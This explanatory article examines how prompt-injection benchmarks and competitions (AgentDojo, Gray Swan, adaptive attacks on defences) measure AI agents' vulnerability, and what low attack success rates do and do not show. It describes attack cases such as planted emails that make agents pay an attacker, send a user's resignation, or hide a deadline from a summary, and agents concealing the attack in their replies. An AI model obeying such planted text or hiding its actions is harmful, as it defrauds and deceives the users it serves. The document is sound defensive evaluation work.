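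A success rate also depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one worked in every scenario. The share of attempts indicates how much work an attacker faces, and the share of scenarios indicates how often repeated attempts eventually succeed.

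### How AgentDojo builds a test

AgentDojo is the benchmark behind many of the results for FIDES, SPA and CaMeL. To make it, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated versions of an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, and tools that read or change the data. The first version had 74 tools, 97 tasks for the user and 27 goals for the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

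(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

test cases. AgentDojo now offers more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The simulated data has placeholders where an outsider could realistically control the text. The software fills these with planted text and gives the agent the user's request. After the run, ordinary code compares the bank's records before and after. One function checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker received money. The agent may have done both, so each run counts towards both utility under attack and the attack success rate. Running the 97 tasks without planted text gives the utility without attack.

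Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because planted text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying it out. In one of AgentDojo's travel tests, the attacker's goal was to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often completed only half of the goal. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to check whether it can achieve them.

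In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly for this reason, but the pattern has not lasted. In the Gray Swan competition, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were slightly harder to attack, though the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. How easy a model was to attack depended more on which company had trained it.

### What counts as evidence

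A test can judge an attack by four kinds of evidence, and each can miss something.

| Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The agent's reply | Actions that the agent doesn't mention |
| Its tool calls | Whether an action took effect; requests that other programs make |
| The resulting state | Leaks that change no record, such as a web request |
| Network traffic | False answers; wrong payments inside the company's own systems |

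The list of allowed domains in the Silent Egress experiments would pass a test based on network traffic, which measures whether the restriction works. It would fail a test based on tool calls, because those measure the model's resistance, and the model showed none.

In most scenarios of Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted as a success only if it passed two checks. Code checked the agent's actions against the attacker's goal, and a language model scored whether the agent's reply concealed the attack. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published attack success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check on the reply, so its attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% is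 more relevant to a company worried about its payroll, because a theft harms the company even if the agent admits to it.

### Newer tests and the harms they leave out

AgentDojo doesn't cover an agent that does several tasks in a row without clearing its context. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant text instructing such an agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attack needs. This gap makes some defences look more effective than they are. One defence, which has the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but a delayed attack could get past it. AgentDojo would also fail to detect the false note about telephone checks, because the note does no harm until an email arrives six weeks later.

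The Gray Swan competition added coding agents and agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Its attackers were people, who could revise their text after each failure. But the agent had only one turn to act, so the competition doesn't measure delayed corruption either. MemoryDojo and similar benchmarks do measure it, but they test memory separately.

Harm to readers is harder to test because it depends on what a person comes to believe. A hotel could plant text in its listing that makes an agent recommend it. The agent would have used only the tools the user wanted and changed no records, so a test that checks only the resulting state would miss the harm. The competition's check on replies is closer to a test of this harm. In one scenario, a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The check establishes that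 the summary gives no sign of this, but not that a person would be deceived. Li and colleagues had to recruit 303 people to measure whether readers are deceived.

These benchmarks also measure little about the harm from mistakes that agents make without being attacked. They count paying the wrong supplier as a failed task, the same as paying nobody, although paying the wrong supplier loses the company money.

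Other tests extend AgentDojo's approach. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one for several agents working together. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and its attackers try to steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes to systems. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo to see whether comparisons between models still hold when the attack comes by a different route.

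### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Another weakness of benchmarks with fixed attacks is that defenders can prepare for those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt, for example by marking text according to its source (spotlighting) or repeating the user's request after untrusted text. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The remaining two use information the attacker supposedly lacks. One of these, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, planted text probably caused it. The second run requires additional computation.

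All the attacks repeated the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the best candidates. The researchers automated this cycle in three ways: using a model's internal gradients to choose changes, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and having a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

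The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and the adaptive attack is the rewriting search, which could query the agent up to 800 times per case. Success rates come from 80 of AgentDojo's cases. The last column covers only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
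| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeated user request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also resisted the search best, but it cut utility almost in half, so some of its resistance is like that of the assistant that refuses everything.

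The other five defences did no better, though the researchers tested some of them on other benchmarks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both of which mainly target jailbreaks. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case.

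A fixed attack can also make a model look safe when it has no added defence. AgentDojo's attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, while the search had a 75% success rate. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, the best result for any defence on that model. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with one automated run, and the best individual who tried all 29 reached only 75%. Most participants were much less effective. In one MELON scenario, the share of successful attempts against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON therefore hindered the typical attacker, although it didn't stop the best ones.

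#### What defenders can reply

The median attack took 13 to 46 queries, and sending a few dozen emails costs nothing, so the results are still largely relevant to real attackers who don't get 800 tries. The search had a bigger advantage in receiving the filters' confidence scores and watching the agent's responses. A fraudster who emails the office assistant usually can't do either, but he can buy access to the same filter and model and practise on them. This practice helps him less against a company whose configuration he can't copy. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

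The tests excluded CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks would have failed in most of the selected cases. The paper recommends testing such designs on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

Developers have responded by building their own adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for its browser agent. The attacker is a model trained by reinforcement learning. It tries a text on a simulated agent, reads the agent's private reasoning and revises the text before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and released the retrained agent to all users.

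OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests and the company had trained a stronger attacker. This approach answers part of the criticism. Nasr and colleagues recall that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, while training against attacks optimised during training gave real protection. That protection covered only the kinds of attack used, so a developer's own attacker can't replace outsiders with different ideas.

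### Results from system cards and competitions

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some of the figures from 2026 follow, including several from an independent tracker that Gray Swan launched late in the year.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
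| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, safeguards on | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 64.7% |
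| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the coding result for Opus 4.8. The benchmark results come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tracker results are from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. OpenAI reports the percentage of attacks that fail rather than the percentage that succeed. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which means that 2.87% of attacks succeeded.

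The figures for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5, whose single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.2%, come from different attacks on different tasks, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is less safe. Even one model's rate varies between tests. Opus 4.8 has a single-attempt rate of 0.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark and 7.03% for coding without safeguards. Cards from the same developer may not be comparable over time either. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5's resistance partly with a new benchmark, so a lower number than on an earlier card need not mean a safer model.

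Results from the same benchmark are easier to compare. Opus 5's 2.0%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0%, is good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better, although Anthropic chose to publish the comparison. Gray Swan states that it funds its public tracker itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron was the model most vulnerable to prompt injection, so the results show no sign of favouring Nvidia.

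PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker lists an attack success rate of 2.5% for that model, so PromptArmor's claim is wrong or out of date.

#### Where the attacks come from

The model from which attacks are collected can change a ranking as much as the task can. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A benchmark that collects its attacks from weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

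The competition's success rates average over skilled and unskilled attempts, so it is doubtful that they are an upper bound for a single exchange. The organisers call them an upper bound because the attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But in the replay, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the competition.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models succeeded. In a test with selected attacks from the competition, one query broke 20–60% of the targeted rules, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models. Attacks on confidentiality succeeded more often through planted text (29.8%) than through direct requests (7.8%).

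### Repeated attempts

Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

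Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, so further attempts add less once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones. The formula therefore usually overestimates the average success rate over many scenarios, though it can underestimate the success rate of an attacker who learns from each failure.

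#### No successes

A result of zero has a margin of error too. The highest success rate that is still compatible with no successes in *n* independent trials, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For 600 trials, *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/600</sup>, or about 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. An attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

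No attack succeeded in APPA's 600 runs, but those runs repeated only 20 scenarios. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to 20 trials, and the true attack success rate could be as high as 14%. The correct upper bound lies between 14% and the lower figure that 600 independent trials would give, depending on how much repeated runs vary.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That would be a very good result, but it wouldn't justify the word "solved".

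### From a low score to "safe to deploy"

Suppose a vendor reports that none of 600 attacks on the office assistant succeeded, and concludes that the assistant is safe to deploy. The conclusion needs at least five more premises:

1. The assistant still did its work during the test.
2. The verdict covered every harm that matters to the company.
3. The attacks were as good as the ones the company will face.
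4. The company will run the same system that the vendor tested.
5. The company can tolerate the losses that the remaining success rate allows.

The vendor can show that the assistant did its work by publishing its utility with and without attack. If utility fell from 74% to 39%, as it did with PIGuard, the clerk would again be doing much of the work herself and might switch the restriction off.

The harms a test should cover depend on where the company's assistant sends its outputs. If the assistant changes payments, the test should inspect the payment records. If a clerk relies on its summaries, someone also has to compare them with the original emails. A test in the style of AgentDojo would not examine the assistant's long-term memory.

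The weakest premise is that the attacks are good enough. Trajectory Labs made 720 unsuccessful attempts on Claude Code's automated reviewer by running 72 scenarios ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that system and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. The material he planted contained no harmful requests, but it set up the situation so that the agent's own reasonable steps led to the harm. The two results are compatible, because the margin of error for the 720 attempts applies only to attacks like those. Even 7,200 attempts of the same kind might not have revealed the weakness.

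The tested system and its settings also have to match those in use. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface. Most models in the Gray Swan competition ran with reasoning off, and in the replayed attacks Kimi K2 was somewhat more vulnerable without reasoning (35% against 30%). A new tool or model version can therefore make an old result irrelevant.

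The last premise is how much money the company would lose. If the success rate were 0.5% and a fraudster sent a hundred emails a year, the company would lose a payment about once every two years on average. At £18,400 per payment, the average loss would be £9,200 a year, which the company can weigh against the clerk's saved time. A cap on payments or a telephone check would reduce the loss without changing the success rate.

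If the company removed the account number field from the payment form, it would no longer need to estimate how often planted text causes the model to enter a new number. It would instead need to check the code for other ways to change an account, such as a second tool that writes to the supplier records.
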